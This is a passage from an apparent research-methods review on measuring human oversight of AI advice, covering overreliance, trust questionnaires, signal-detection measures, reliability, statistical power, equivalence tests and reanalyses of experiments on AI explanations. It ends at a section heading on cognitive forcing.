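More recent work supports the self-report part of the result. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), showing people the AI's answer to visual puzzles made them more accurate, and adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. But on questions from the US law-school admission test, explanations from a language model led to the most agreement with correct answers and the most recovery from wrong ones. A researcher who tested only the puzzles would have concluded that explanations don't improve accuracy.

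### Long series of similar questions

Many experiments give each participant dozens of similar questions in a row, and people may tire of checking the AI's answers. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), Zhang, Tong and colleagues had 47 people identify occupations from 50 short biographies. The AI was wrong exactly once in every five biographies. Some participants answered all 50 in one session, while others did ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart.

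In three of the four conditions, the share of people who accepted the wrong answer rose by about 1.5 percentage points with each block of five, or 13 points from the first block to the last. In the single session, the time spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. Overreliance in a long experiment may thus be partly due to its length.

But if fatigue were the cause, splitting up the series should have reduced overreliance, and it did not. Overreliance trended upward in every group except the one with short sessions and no explanations, where it fell slightly. Zhang and colleagues call the experiment inconclusive. People may come to trust an AI over time however researchers space the questions, and participants complained that ten sessions were tiresome too.

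*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) later found evidence of a similar trend in code review. Reviewers showed behavioural signs of habituation, and their approval rate changed gradually. The approval rate alone cannot show that reviewers became careless, because the code may have improved. Zhang and colleagues' design avoids this problem by putting one known error in every block, so a researcher can report how the hit rate changes during the experiment, not just its average.

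### What trust questionnaires capture

The most widely used questionnaire on trust in AI is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system", from 1 to 7. Seven express trust and five express distrust. The scale's creators treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, so researchers often reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12.

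Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether trust and distrust can be measured as a single dimension. They showed 1,485 people a video of a self-driving car and a video of a chatbot. The AI worked well in one video and failed in the other. A single-dimension model fitted the ratings poorly, and one with separate dimensions for trust and distrust fitted better. The two scores correlated at −0.70, much weaker than the roughly −0.95 that the scale's creators had found. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting the two scores separately, because a person with a middling average could have reasons both to trust and to distrust the AI, or could know nothing about it.

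The evidence for two dimensions is not conclusive. The better model still failed one of the researchers' own standards of fit, and people may respond differently to negatively worded statements whatever the subject. The scores did change strongly with the AI's behaviour, with average trust in the chatbot at 4.57 when it answered correctly and 2.00 when it made mistakes. But its mistakes included saying the sky is brown, so the result does not show that scores would also fall after the subtle errors that matter most in oversight.

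Participants also only watched the AI, so the study could not test whether trust scores predict when people rely on it. Scharowski and colleagues leave that question to future work. Trust is an attitude, so even a questionnaire that measures it identically across groups would not measure overseer skill.

People can notice an AI's errors without losing trust in it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received no feedback were less easily persuaded by an unhelpful assistant's false claims than others were by a helpful assistant's true ones. Yet by the final trial, they were just as likely to trust their assistant. Neither a trust score nor a score for resisting false claims would have shown on its own that participants resisted the claims but drew no conclusion about the assistant.

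### Decisions beyond accept or reject

Hit and false-alarm rates assume that an overseer either accepts or rejects each output. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that this misses much of how clinicians use AI. They give four reasons:

- Clinicians may follow part of a recommendation, or take an idea from it, without accepting the whole.
- An experiment usually shows the AI's advice just before a decision, but in a hospital the same system may send an alert at the bedside or sort patients by urgency, sometimes after the doctor has already ordered treatment.
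- The AI's task may be only a small part of the clinician's. A wrong diagnosis could still prompt a doctor to order a test that helps the patient.
- Clinicians find uses that the designers did not plan, such as showing an AI's explanation to a patient or using it to justify a decision to colleagues.

The first and third points bear most directly on error-catching. If an AI's report contains nine sound findings and one false one, a doctor who keeps the nine and deletes the false one has done what an overseer should, but a researcher who scores the report as a whole has no good way to record this. In psychometric terms, accept-or-reject scoring under-represents the construct. The paper argues from examples and does not measure how often such cases occur. Its subject is also the value of AI to clinicians, which is broader than oversight. A doctor who explains a diagnosis well with the AI's help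 may still have failed to notice that the diagnosis is wrong.

Sivaraman and colleagues suggest keeping measures of reliance but using them in more realistic tasks, such as having radiologists write their diagnosis in free text, as they do for real patients. A researcher could then score each finding separately and still calculate hit and false-alarm rates, while allowing for radiologists who accept only part of the AI's advice. But someone would have to judge whether each finding is correct, and these judgements would add errors of their own.

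### Choosing between control and realism

Simple tasks produce far more data in the same amount of time. Zhang and colleagues' participants each judged ten wrong answers in about 23 minutes. The programmers each encountered two silent defects, so their individual success rates could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse to rank people. Silent-defect tasks took about eight minutes on average. If the other tasks took as long, giving each programmer ten silent defects in the same mix of tasks would require 30 tasks and about four hours.

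This makes simple tasks the better choice for detecting small differences between conditions or estimating each person's d'. They are poor predictors of how many errors overseers will miss at work, because that depends on how rare the errors are, how hard they are to spot and what else the overseer has to do. Researchers also can't assume that the better of two interfaces in a simple task will be better in a real one. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiments, the interface that people trusted more in the simple task was the one they trusted less in the real task.

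An experimenter can keep the real task and vary how often errors occur. One group would check output with many planted errors of several kinds, graded for difficulty, and a second group would check output with errors about as rare as they are at work. The first group would see enough errors for the experimenter to estimate d', which measures how well people tell wrong answers from right ones. Comparing the second group with the first would show how far the criterion, or people's readiness to call an answer wrong, moves when errors are rare. The second group would need to check far more output, because if 2% of answers are wrong, its members must read about 500 answers between them to see ten errors.

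## Reliability, sample size and what a null result shows

When errors are rare, each overseer may see only a handful, and luck then has a large effect on her observed hit rate. Suppose an overseer who catches half of all errors in the long run takes a test that contains five. The standard error of her observed hit rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 5), or 0.22, and she has a 3 in 8 chance of scoring at most 20% or at least 80%. If overseers A and B, with true hit rates of 0.40 and 0.60, each see five errors, A will catch more than B 17% of the time, and they will tie 20% of the time.

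### Reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. Classical test theory treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E, and defines reliability as

ρ = variance of T / variance of X

A reliability of 1 means that scores contain no measurement error, and 0 means that they differ only by chance. If true hit rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a test with five errors to find has a reliability of only 0.33.

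The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a test that is k times as long, provided the added items are like the existing ones:

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Raising the reliability from 0.33 to 0.80, a common standard for judging individuals, would take about eight times as many errors, or 40 per person. With a 90%-accurate AI, each participant would have to check about 400 answers to see 40 errors.

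Low reliability also makes relationships harder to detect. The observed correlation between two measures is their true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Suppose that hit rates and solo skill truly correlate at 0.50, and that the test of solo skill has a reliability of 0.80. With five errors per person, the observed correlation would be about 0.26, and a study would need about 117 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with 29 if both measures were perfectly reliable. A small study that finds no link between solo skill and error-catching is therefore weak evidence that the two are unrelated.

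### Difference scores and the reliability paradox

To find out who gained most from a course, a researcher would subtract each person's score before it from her score after it. If the two scores have the same variance and the same reliability ρ, and correlate at r, the reliability of the difference is

(ρ − r) / (1 − r)

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.80 and correlate at 0.70, the difference between their scores has a reliability of only 0.33. Subtracting removes the stable differences between people that both scores share but keeps the errors in both. Sensitivity, d', is also a difference, z(H) − z(FA), where H is the hit rate and FA is the false-alarm rate. Here subtracting removes people's general readiness to reject, as it should, but keeps the noise in both rates.

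Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, tested students twice, about three weeks apart, on seven well-known laboratory tasks. In one task, students pressed a key to show which way an arrow pointed, and responded more slowly when the surrounding arrows pointed the other way. In the first study, their response times had reliabilities of 0.74 with matching arrows and 0.66 with conflicting ones, but the slowdown had a reliability of 0.40. In another task, students saw large letters made up of small ones. They identified the large letters faster than the small ones, by a similar average amount in both sessions, but the reliability of this advantage was zero.

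An effect that is about the same in everyone can be easy to replicate but nearly useless for ranking people. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, explains that measurement noise lowers both reliability and statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. Real differences between people raise reliability because they are what a ranking measures, but they lower the power of a test of the average effect because they make results more spread out.

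Reliability still matters for comparisons between groups, and *Clarifying the reliability paradox* corrects the misreading that it does not. If noise lowers reliability to 0.33, a true difference of 0.50 standard deviations between groups will look like 0.29. Adding participants can make up for this when the researcher wants to know whether a course works on average, but it will not show more precisely which participants benefited.

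Better tasks can improve reliability. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes redesigned tasks that gave reliable individual scores in under 100 trials each. But reliability alone is a poor reason to choose a measure. The most consistently reliable instrument that Hedge and colleagues used was an impulsiveness questionnaire, with reliabilities from 0.70 to 0.91. A confidence questionnaire could be just as reliable and still be a poor measure of whether people catch errors.

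### How many decisions a comparison needs

Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a standard formula for comparing two proportions, P₁ and P₂. For 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent decisions needed in each group is

m = 7.85 × [P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂)] / (P₁ − P₂)²

Suppose a course raises the hit rate from 0.40 to 0.60, false alarms stay at 0.05 and the AI is right 90% of the time. Since joint accuracy gives each point of hit rate a weight of only 1 − p, where p is the AI's accuracy, it rises by two points:

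| Outcome | Without the course | With the course | Decisions needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint accuracy | 0.895 | 0.915 | 3,370, on all outputs |
| Hit rate | 0.40 | 0.60 | 95, on wrong outputs |

The AI would make 95 errors in about 950 answers. A researcher who scores hits separately therefore needs less than a third as much data, even without planting errors. Planting errors reduces the amount further, though she must include enough correct answers to measure false alarms.

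### Repeated answers by the same person

These figures assume that every decision is independent, but a person who catches one error is more likely than others to catch the next. Rutterford and colleagues multiply the sample size by a design effect:

1 + (n − 1)ρ

Donner, Birkett and Buck proposed this correction for trials that randomise whole groups, such as clinics or schools, where n is the number of people in each group. In an oversight experiment, n is the number of decisions per person, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of variance in single decisions that comes from differences between people. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians judged four cases each, and the study plan allowed for correlations between 0.1 and 0.4, which give design effects of 1.3 to 2.2.

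If each person sees five errors and the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.2, the design effect is 1.8. The test of the hit rate then needs 170 decisions on wrong outputs per group, or 34 people. For joint accuracy, with 50 answers per person, even a correlation of 0.05 gives a design effect of 3.45, which raises the requirement to about 11,600 decisions per group, or 233 people.

Having each person check more answers helps only up to a point, because one person's decisions can never count as more than 1/ρ independent decisions, or 20 at a correlation of 0.05. An experiment with 300 participants in two equal groups would therefore provide at most 3,000 independent decisions per group, however many answers they checked. That is fewer than the 3,370 needed for joint accuracy. The same participants could be enough to test the hit rate if each saw a single wrong answer.

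### A limited set of questions

Adding participants cannot make up for having too few questions. Suppose a course raises the hit rate by 20 points on average, and that the gain varies across errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. If every participant is tested on the same five errors, a researcher who wants to generalise to other errors of the same kind has at most a 61% chance of detecting the improvement, even with unlimited participants. With ten errors, the limit rises to 89%.

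Riedl and Weidmann's reanalysis of the experiment by Bansal and colleagues shows how much the sample of questions can matter. On 20 questions from a law-school admission test, people with an AI were right 69.3% of the time, and the AI alone 65.0%. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a random sample, the advantage was 4.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 9.9, so it might not hold for other questions from the same test. The advantage did generalise on two sets of 50 product reviews. Null results are uncertain for the same reason. The AI was wrong on only seven of the 20 law-school questions, and a course that appears useless on seven errors might work on others.

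Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example 40 participants and 40 items. They also show that standardised effect sizes depend on the length of the test. In a large study of word recognition, the same 16-millisecond effect was 0.19 standard deviations when they averaged each person's times over 20 words, and 0.87 when they averaged over 420. Comparisons between oversight experiments of different lengths should therefore use effects in percentage points, alongside the AI's accuracy.

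### No significant difference and no difference that matters

A nonsignificant result may mean that an effect is negligible or that the study could not detect it. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles that discussed a nonsignificant finding. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treated the finding as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% explicitly said that the study might have missed an effect. None of the 599 stated the smallest effect of interest.

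Research on AI assistance has the same problem of low power, though some researchers report it openly. *It makes you think* (2025), a study of prompts meant to encourage critical thinking about AI output, had 12 people in each condition. The study had a 47% chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations on its questionnaires, which is large by convention. The effects it observed were smaller, at just under 0.5 standard deviations.

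An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes the usual method, two one-sided tests. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect that matters in each direction, which sets an upper and a lower bound. She then tests whether the true effect could be as large as the upper bound or as low as the lower one. If she rejects both possibilities at the 5% level, she concludes that any effect is too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the bounds.

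Here are three invented studies of a course, with changes in the hit rate in percentage points and bounds of ±10:

| Estimate | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −4 to +8 | −3 to +7 | No difference that matters |
| +2 | −22 to +26 | −18 to +22 | Inconclusive |
| +3 | +1 to +5 | +1 to +5 | A real difference, but too small to matter |

The first two studies have the same estimate, and neither result is statistically significant, but only the first study shows that the course made little difference to the hit rate. The first study would need about 540 independent decisions on wrong outputs per group, and the second would need about 34.

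Choosing the bounds requires judgement, and Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting them before the study. A hospital might reason that a 10-point rise in the hit rate would catch ten more errors per thousand cases with a 90%-accurate AI, and that fewer would not justify the cost of the course. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, a replication of a brain-stimulation study, instead used as its bound the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. This is a fair test of whether the original evidence was convincing, but if the original study was small, the bound is wide and may include effects that matter to a hospital.

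Bounds for joint accuracy need care because a small change in joint accuracy can reflect a large change in the hit rate. A researcher might consider a three-point change negligible and obtain a 90% interval from −1 to +2. If the AI is 90% accurate and the false-alarm rate is constant, the hit rate could have fallen by 10 points or risen by 20. To rule out a 10-point change in hit rate, she would need bounds of one point on joint accuracy. If the course truly had no effect, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within those bounds would take about 16,100 independent decisions per group. Testing the hit rate directly would take about 410 per group, all on wrong outputs. If false alarms could also have changed, equivalence in joint accuracy would not show that the hit rate was unchanged.

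### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. To compare "no effect" with "some effect", the researcher has to say how large any effect would probably be. Suppose she expects changes in the hit rate to centre on zero with a standard deviation of 15 points. The data from the first study in the table are then 4.1 times as probable if the course has no effect as if it has one. The data from the second are only 1.6 times as probable, so they barely distinguish the two hypotheses.

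The result depends on that expectation. If she allows for very large effects, with a standard deviation of 50 points, the factors in favour of no effect rise to 13.4 and 4.2. The small study then seems to support the null hypothesis, but only because the alternative is implausible. A Bayes factor also usually compares the alternative with an effect of exactly zero, so with enough data it can favour a real effect that is too small to matter. Reporting the interval as well lets readers judge how large the effect might be.

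### Checking a null result

Consider an invented experiment in which 60 people take a course and 60 do not. Each checks 50 answers from an AI, five of them wrong:

| | Without the course | With the course | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint accuracy | 89.5% | 89.9% | +0.4 (−2.4 to +3.3) |
| Hit rate | 40% | 55% | +15 (+4 to +26) |
| False-alarm rate | 5.0% | 6.2% | +1.2 (−1.6 to +4.0) |

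The intervals assume intraclass correlations of 0.05 for joint accuracy, 0.2 for hits and 0.1 for false alarms. A report that gave only joint accuracy would present this as a null result. Five questions help to show what such a result means:

1. Could the metric have moved? With constant false alarms, a 15-point rise in the hit rate adds 1.5 points to joint accuracy. The interval extends almost three points either side of the estimate, so the experiment had little chance of detecting even that improvement.
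2. Does the study report both hit and false-alarm rates? Here they reveal an improvement that joint accuracy missed. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reported equivalent rates when it tested analyses written by a language model as an addition to AI advice. It found no significant change in accuracy, in the acceptance of wrong advice or in the rejection of correct advice. There was thus no sign that opposite changes had cancelled out, although small effects could have gone undetected.
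3. Did the criterion shift? In the invented experiment, c fell from 0.95 to 0.71, so people who took the course were readier to reject. Their d' was also higher, at 1.66 compared with 1.39, but the interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.10 to 0.64. The course may have taught people to recognise errors, or mostly to be more suspicious.
4. Were the scores comparable? Both groups should have checked the same saved answers, or at least shared some anchor items.
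5. Is the interval narrow enough to exclude effects that matter? It should allow for repeated answers by the same person and, if the researcher wants to generalise, for the choice of questions. If all 120 people saw the same five errors, the true uncertainty about other errors is greater than the table suggests.

When no simple formula applies, researchers can use simulation to estimate how large an effect their study could have detected. Riedl and Weidmann found no sign that the AI helped some people more on hard questions and others more on easy ones. They then added such differences to simulated data and repeated the analysis. It had at least an 80% chance of detecting the differences when they reached 16% of the variance in people's overall benefit from the AI. The null result therefore rules out large differences of this kind, but not small ones.

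### What a charge of artifact needs

An insensitive metric could have hidden an effect, but its insensitivity doesn't show that an effect existed. If a course shows no overall effect, a researcher who wants to find one can keep testing subgroups, such as novices, experts, easy questions and hard questions, until a result is significant. If the course does nothing and she tests ten independent subgroups at the 5% level, she has a 40% chance of at least one false positive. With 20 subgroups, the chance is 64%. Brysbaert and Stevens warn that researchers sometimes rewrite their hypotheses to fit such findings, which makes false positives more common than the 5% threshold implies.

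Trying several measures carries the same risk. Scoring wrong and correct AI answers separately is easier to defend than choosing an arbitrary subgroup, because the arithmetic of joint accuracy justifies it before anyone sees the data. But researchers should still name the measures in advance and correct for their number. The sepsis study split its cases by the quality of the AI's advice and used the Holm method, which requires the smallest of four p-values to be below 0.0125 to be significant at the 5% level.

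If the researcher in the invented experiment had planned to test the hit rate, she could use the higher rate to argue that the null result was an artifact. To claim that the course improved discernment, she would need another experiment with d' as its stated outcome. With about 230 people per group, that experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one observed.

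## Null results on AI explanations and advice

Designers add explanations to AI advice partly to help people see when the AI is wrong. A reader who sees which words led an AI to call a review positive may notice that it missed the sarcasm. If explanations work this way, people should reject more wrong answers without rejecting more correct ones. Many experiments have instead measured the joint accuracy of the person and the AI, and often found that showing an explanation with the AI's answer improves it little or not at all compared with showing the answer alone.

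### The overall record

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) combined results from nine articles and found that AI advice with explanations improved people's performance overall. But in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) cite the same analysis as evidence that explanations often add nothing to a bare prediction.

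*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) updated the analysis with 27 articles on classification tasks. People who received explained advice did better than people without help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who received AI advice alone (7,706 participants). The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so even the small average gain may be too high.

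Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, compared human-AI combinations with whichever of the two did better alone. Across 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, the combinations did worse by an average of 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). They did worse where the AI alone was better than the people, and better where the people alone were better than the AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference, according to Big Medium's summary of the paper, *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*.

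Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code the studies. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of people alone and AI alone. Gains over people alone were larger in studies where the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002), but those studies may also differ from the rest in other ways, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

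None of these averages shows whether people catch errors. The better the AI, the harder it is to beat, so the larger deficit in the 2026 analysis need not mean that people have become worse at oversight. A gain over people alone is also ambiguous, because, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out, an intervention can raise accuracy just by making people follow the AI more. Suppose an explanation leads people to accept Δ percentage points more of the AI's answers, right and wrong alike. If the AI's accuracy is p, joint accuracy on a yes-or-no task changes by

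pΔ − (1 − p)Δ = (2p − 1)Δ

If an AI is right 75% of the time and people accept its answers 8 percentage points more often, joint accuracy rises by 4 points, even though people catch fewer of its errors. The small average benefit in Haag's analysis could therefore arise without any improvement in oversight.

Raees and Papangelis looked more directly at appropriate reliance. Among the studies they reviewed, seven reported a positive effect on it, five a negative one and six no explicit effect. They list these common influences:

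| Effect on appropriate reliance | Examples |
|---|---|
| Positive | Cognitive forcing, deductive explanations, second opinions, encouraging mental effort |
| Negative | Difficult tasks, a poor first impression of the AI, self-assessment, domain knowledge |
| None | Explanations by example, explanations by feature, showing the AI's uncertainty |

The tally counts small and large studies equally. If every intervention worked and each study had a 40% chance of detecting the benefit, only about seven of the 18 would report a positive effect. Low power is less able to explain the negative results, but some of those are about circumstances, such as a difficult task, rather than interventions meant to help. The studies also measure different outcomes, and some measure over-reliance but not under-reliance.

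### Bansal and colleagues' experiment

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that earlier studies had reported that explanations improved decisions in settings where the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it. In one of these studies, people classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with the AI, which scored 87.0% by itself. Someone with no ability to recognise a fake would also score 74.6% by accepting a random 83% of the AI's answers and rejecting the rest. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on the same task and found that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by adding human judgement to the AI's answers.

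Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the US law-school admission test, each with four options. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews in each set and 65% of the logic questions. The 1,626 participants each did one task in one condition, with about 100 people per condition:

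- No AI.
- The AI's answer and its confidence.
- The same, with an explanation of the AI's answer. For reviews, this meant highlighting the most influential words. For logic questions, it was a short written argument.
- The same, with explanations for the AI's two most likely answers.
- An adaptive version, which explained the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low.
- For reviews, another adaptive version, in which one of the researchers chose the highlighted phrases.

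Participants learned after each question whether they had been right, and earned money for every correct answer. In the review tasks, they also earned a bonus for answering more than 90% of questions correctly, which they could not do by copying the AI. They therefore had a clear goal and a reason to look for the AI's mistakes.

People who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better on all three tasks than people alone or the AI alone. On beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI. Adding the AI's explanation did not significantly change accuracy on beer reviews (88%, p = 0.24), book reviews (p = 0.22) or logic questions (p = 0.64). Explanations that used phrases chosen by a person worked no better than the AI's.

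The overall scores hid changes in opposite directions. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, accuracy rose by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see these errors, so participants may have learned to rely on the AI less.

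The adaptive explanations were meant to make people doubt the AI when it was unsure, and people did agree with it less often in those cases. But to benefit from that doubt, they also had to tell the AI's errors from its correct answers. In each set of 50 reviews, the 25 on which the AI was least confident contained seven of its eight errors and 18 of its correct answers. A participant who rejected all 25 of those answers and accepted the rest would have caught seven errors but been right on only 62% of the reviews.

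The researchers coded comments from participants who saw explanations. Of these participants, 42% mentioned using the explanations, but only 5% said they used them to check the AI's reasoning, and 9% said they used them to read faster. Even so, on beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw adaptive highlights chosen by a person called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

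### Two reanalyses

Guo and colleagues applied their decision-theoretic framework to the logic questions. The framework measures two losses separately, one from following the AI too often or too rarely and one from following it on the wrong questions. In every condition, people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this caused little loss. Most of their loss came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions. Explanations did not significantly reduce either loss.

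This suggests that making people more sceptical in general, the remedy for over-reliance, would recover few points, whereas showing them where the AI tends to fail might recover more. The size of the loss is uncertain because the main analysis uses the upper-bound benchmark, but the more cautious lower bound led to the same conclusions. Participants never answered before seeing the AI's advice, so the human answers in the benchmark have to come from the separate group that worked alone.

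Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed all three tasks, with 65,840 answers from 1,621 people. They pooled the conditions with AI, so their results concern AI advice in general and not the effect of explanations. Their published figures yield these accuracies:

| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 88% | 82% | 58% |
| AI alone | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| People with AI | 91% | 89% | 69% |
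| When the AI was right: people alone / with AI | 89% / 95% | 81% / 92% | 58% / 83% |
| When the AI was wrong: people alone / with AI | 81% / 70% | 86% / 73% | 59% / 44% |
| Share of attainable gain | 38% | 36% | 21% |

The attainable gain is the improvement people would have made if they had always taken the AI's answer when it was right and otherwise done as well as people working alone. Participants achieved between a fifth and two-fifths of this gain. On each of the 23 questions that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it.

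On the two review tasks, the accuracies also give hit and false-alarm rates. People with the AI rejected 70% of its wrong answers and 5% of its correct ones on book reviews, and 73% and 8% on beer reviews. People who worked alone can be scored in the same way, by counting how often their answers contradicted the AI's, which they had not seen:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
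| Book reviews, alone | 81% | 11% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Book reviews, with AI | 70% | 5% | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Beer reviews, alone | 86% | 19% | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| Beer reviews, with AI | 73% | 8% | 2.0 | 0.4 |

These values are approximate because they average over many people and conditions, but the pattern is clear. AI advice hardly changed d', which measures people's ability to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. It raised the criterion, c, so people needed more evidence before contradicting the AI. This helped them because the AI was right 84% of the time, so agreeing with it was usually correct.

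The losses on the 23 errors are therefore weaker evidence of poor judgement than they seem. Anyone who gives weight to advice will do worse when it is wrong. On beer reviews, participants with the same d' would have maximised joint accuracy by using a criterion that caught only 57% of the AI's errors, rather than the 73% they did catch. This would have raised joint accuracy from 89% to about 90%. Participants were paid for correct answers, so if anything they rejected the AI's answers too often. Their behaviour would be a problem in a job where a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm.

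Participants' advantage over the AI alone also depended on the decision to match the AI's accuracy to people's. If participants kept the same rates, they would stop beating the AI once its accuracy reached about 94% on book reviews, 90% on beer reviews and 72% on logic questions. In Riedl and Weidmann's analysis, the advantage on logic questions may not extend to other questions from the same test, but the losses on the AI's errors extend to similar questions on all three tasks, at about 11, 13 and 14 points.

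### Whether Bansal and colleagues' null results hide a gain

The answer differs between the three tasks. On beer reviews, the published averages and standard deviations imply that explaining the AI's answer changed joint accuracy by between −2.5 and +0.6 points. Explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's answers. Since participants on this task rejected too many, that change alone should have raised joint accuracy slightly, and better discernment would have raised it further. Joint accuracy did not rise, so any hidden gain in discernment was probably small. The null result therefore holds for these 50 reviews, and the results split by AI correctness suggest that explanations shifted participants' criterion for accepting answers. The AI made only eight errors in the set, so the result might differ with other kinds of error.

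For book reviews, there is too little data to tell whether the improvement on the AI's errors is real or due to chance. Each condition had roughly 100 people who each judged eight AI errors, giving about 800 decisions on wrong answers. If one person's decisions correlate at 0.2, those 800 provide as much information as about 330 independent decisions. Reliably detecting a rise in the hit rate from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 independent decisions per condition.

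The published accuracies on the logic questions can't be used to judge how well participants spotted the AI's errors, because they combine spotting errors with correcting them. Each question had four options, so a participant could reject a wrong answer and then choose another wrong one. The AI also made only seven errors. Bansal and colleagues use only a graph to show how accuracy with each type of explanation differed by whether the AI was correct, but they released their data, so other researchers could calculate the separate rates.

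### Explanations written by a language model

Marusich and colleagues tested whether more fluent explanations would do better. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a given amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, and all but one group also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Each person judged 20 cases and learned after each whether the answer was right.

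The researchers had predicted that persuasion would reduce accuracy, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44). The rate at which people followed the AI did differ (p = 0.03), and was significantly higher with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase it further. When Marusich and colleagues separated right predictions from wrong ones, much of the increase appeared to come from people following wrong predictions more often.

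One would expect this pattern if explanations raised acceptance without raising accuracy. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so if acceptance of right and wrong predictions had risen equally, joint accuracy would have risen by 0.4 points for every point of acceptance. For joint accuracy to stay exactly the same, acceptance of wrong predictions had to rise about 2.3 times as much as acceptance of right ones. People would then have become more willing to accept the AI's answers and perhaps worse at telling which were wrong.

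But the null result on accuracy is imprecise. With 80 people per type of explanation and 20 cases each, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 4.5 points or more. Each person also saw a different random selection from 46 cases, so the AI's accuracy would vary between participants with a standard deviation of roughly 8 points. This adds noise to joint accuracy that is unrelated to the participant.

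Another analysis has the same weakness. Without persuasive explanations, 49 of 160 people scored higher than the AI, compared with 37 of 160 with them. That difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence favours a shifted criterion over a hidden gain in skill. It is uncertain whether discernment also fell, because the paper gives the rates for right and wrong predictions only in a graph, and that analysis was exploratory. In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, the criterion also shifted without a significant change in accuracy, but the puzzles measured people's readiness to report a theme rather than to reject an AI's answer.

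### A difference that joint accuracy missed

Joint accuracy concealed a difference between two types of AI explanation in an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on the fat content of meals. People had a hit rate of 63% and a false-alarm rate of 22% when the AI showed similar meals, compared with 48% and 19% when it listed the ingredients it had recognised.

The 15-point difference in hit rate raises joint accuracy by 3.75 points when the AI is right 75% of the time. The lower false-alarm rate with ingredients offsets 2.25 of those points, leaving a difference of 1.5 points. Sensitivity was higher with similar meals than with ingredients (d' of 1.10 compared with 0.83), and the criterion was lower (0.22 compared with 0.46). Similar meals seem to have made people more discerning and more willing to challenge the AI. The published averages don't include the uncertainty in d', so the evidence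 for a difference in hit rate is stronger than the evidence for a difference in discernment.

By contrast, the null result in *From Text to Trust* passes the same check, at least for large effects, because neither rate changed significantly.

### Cognitive forcing and training

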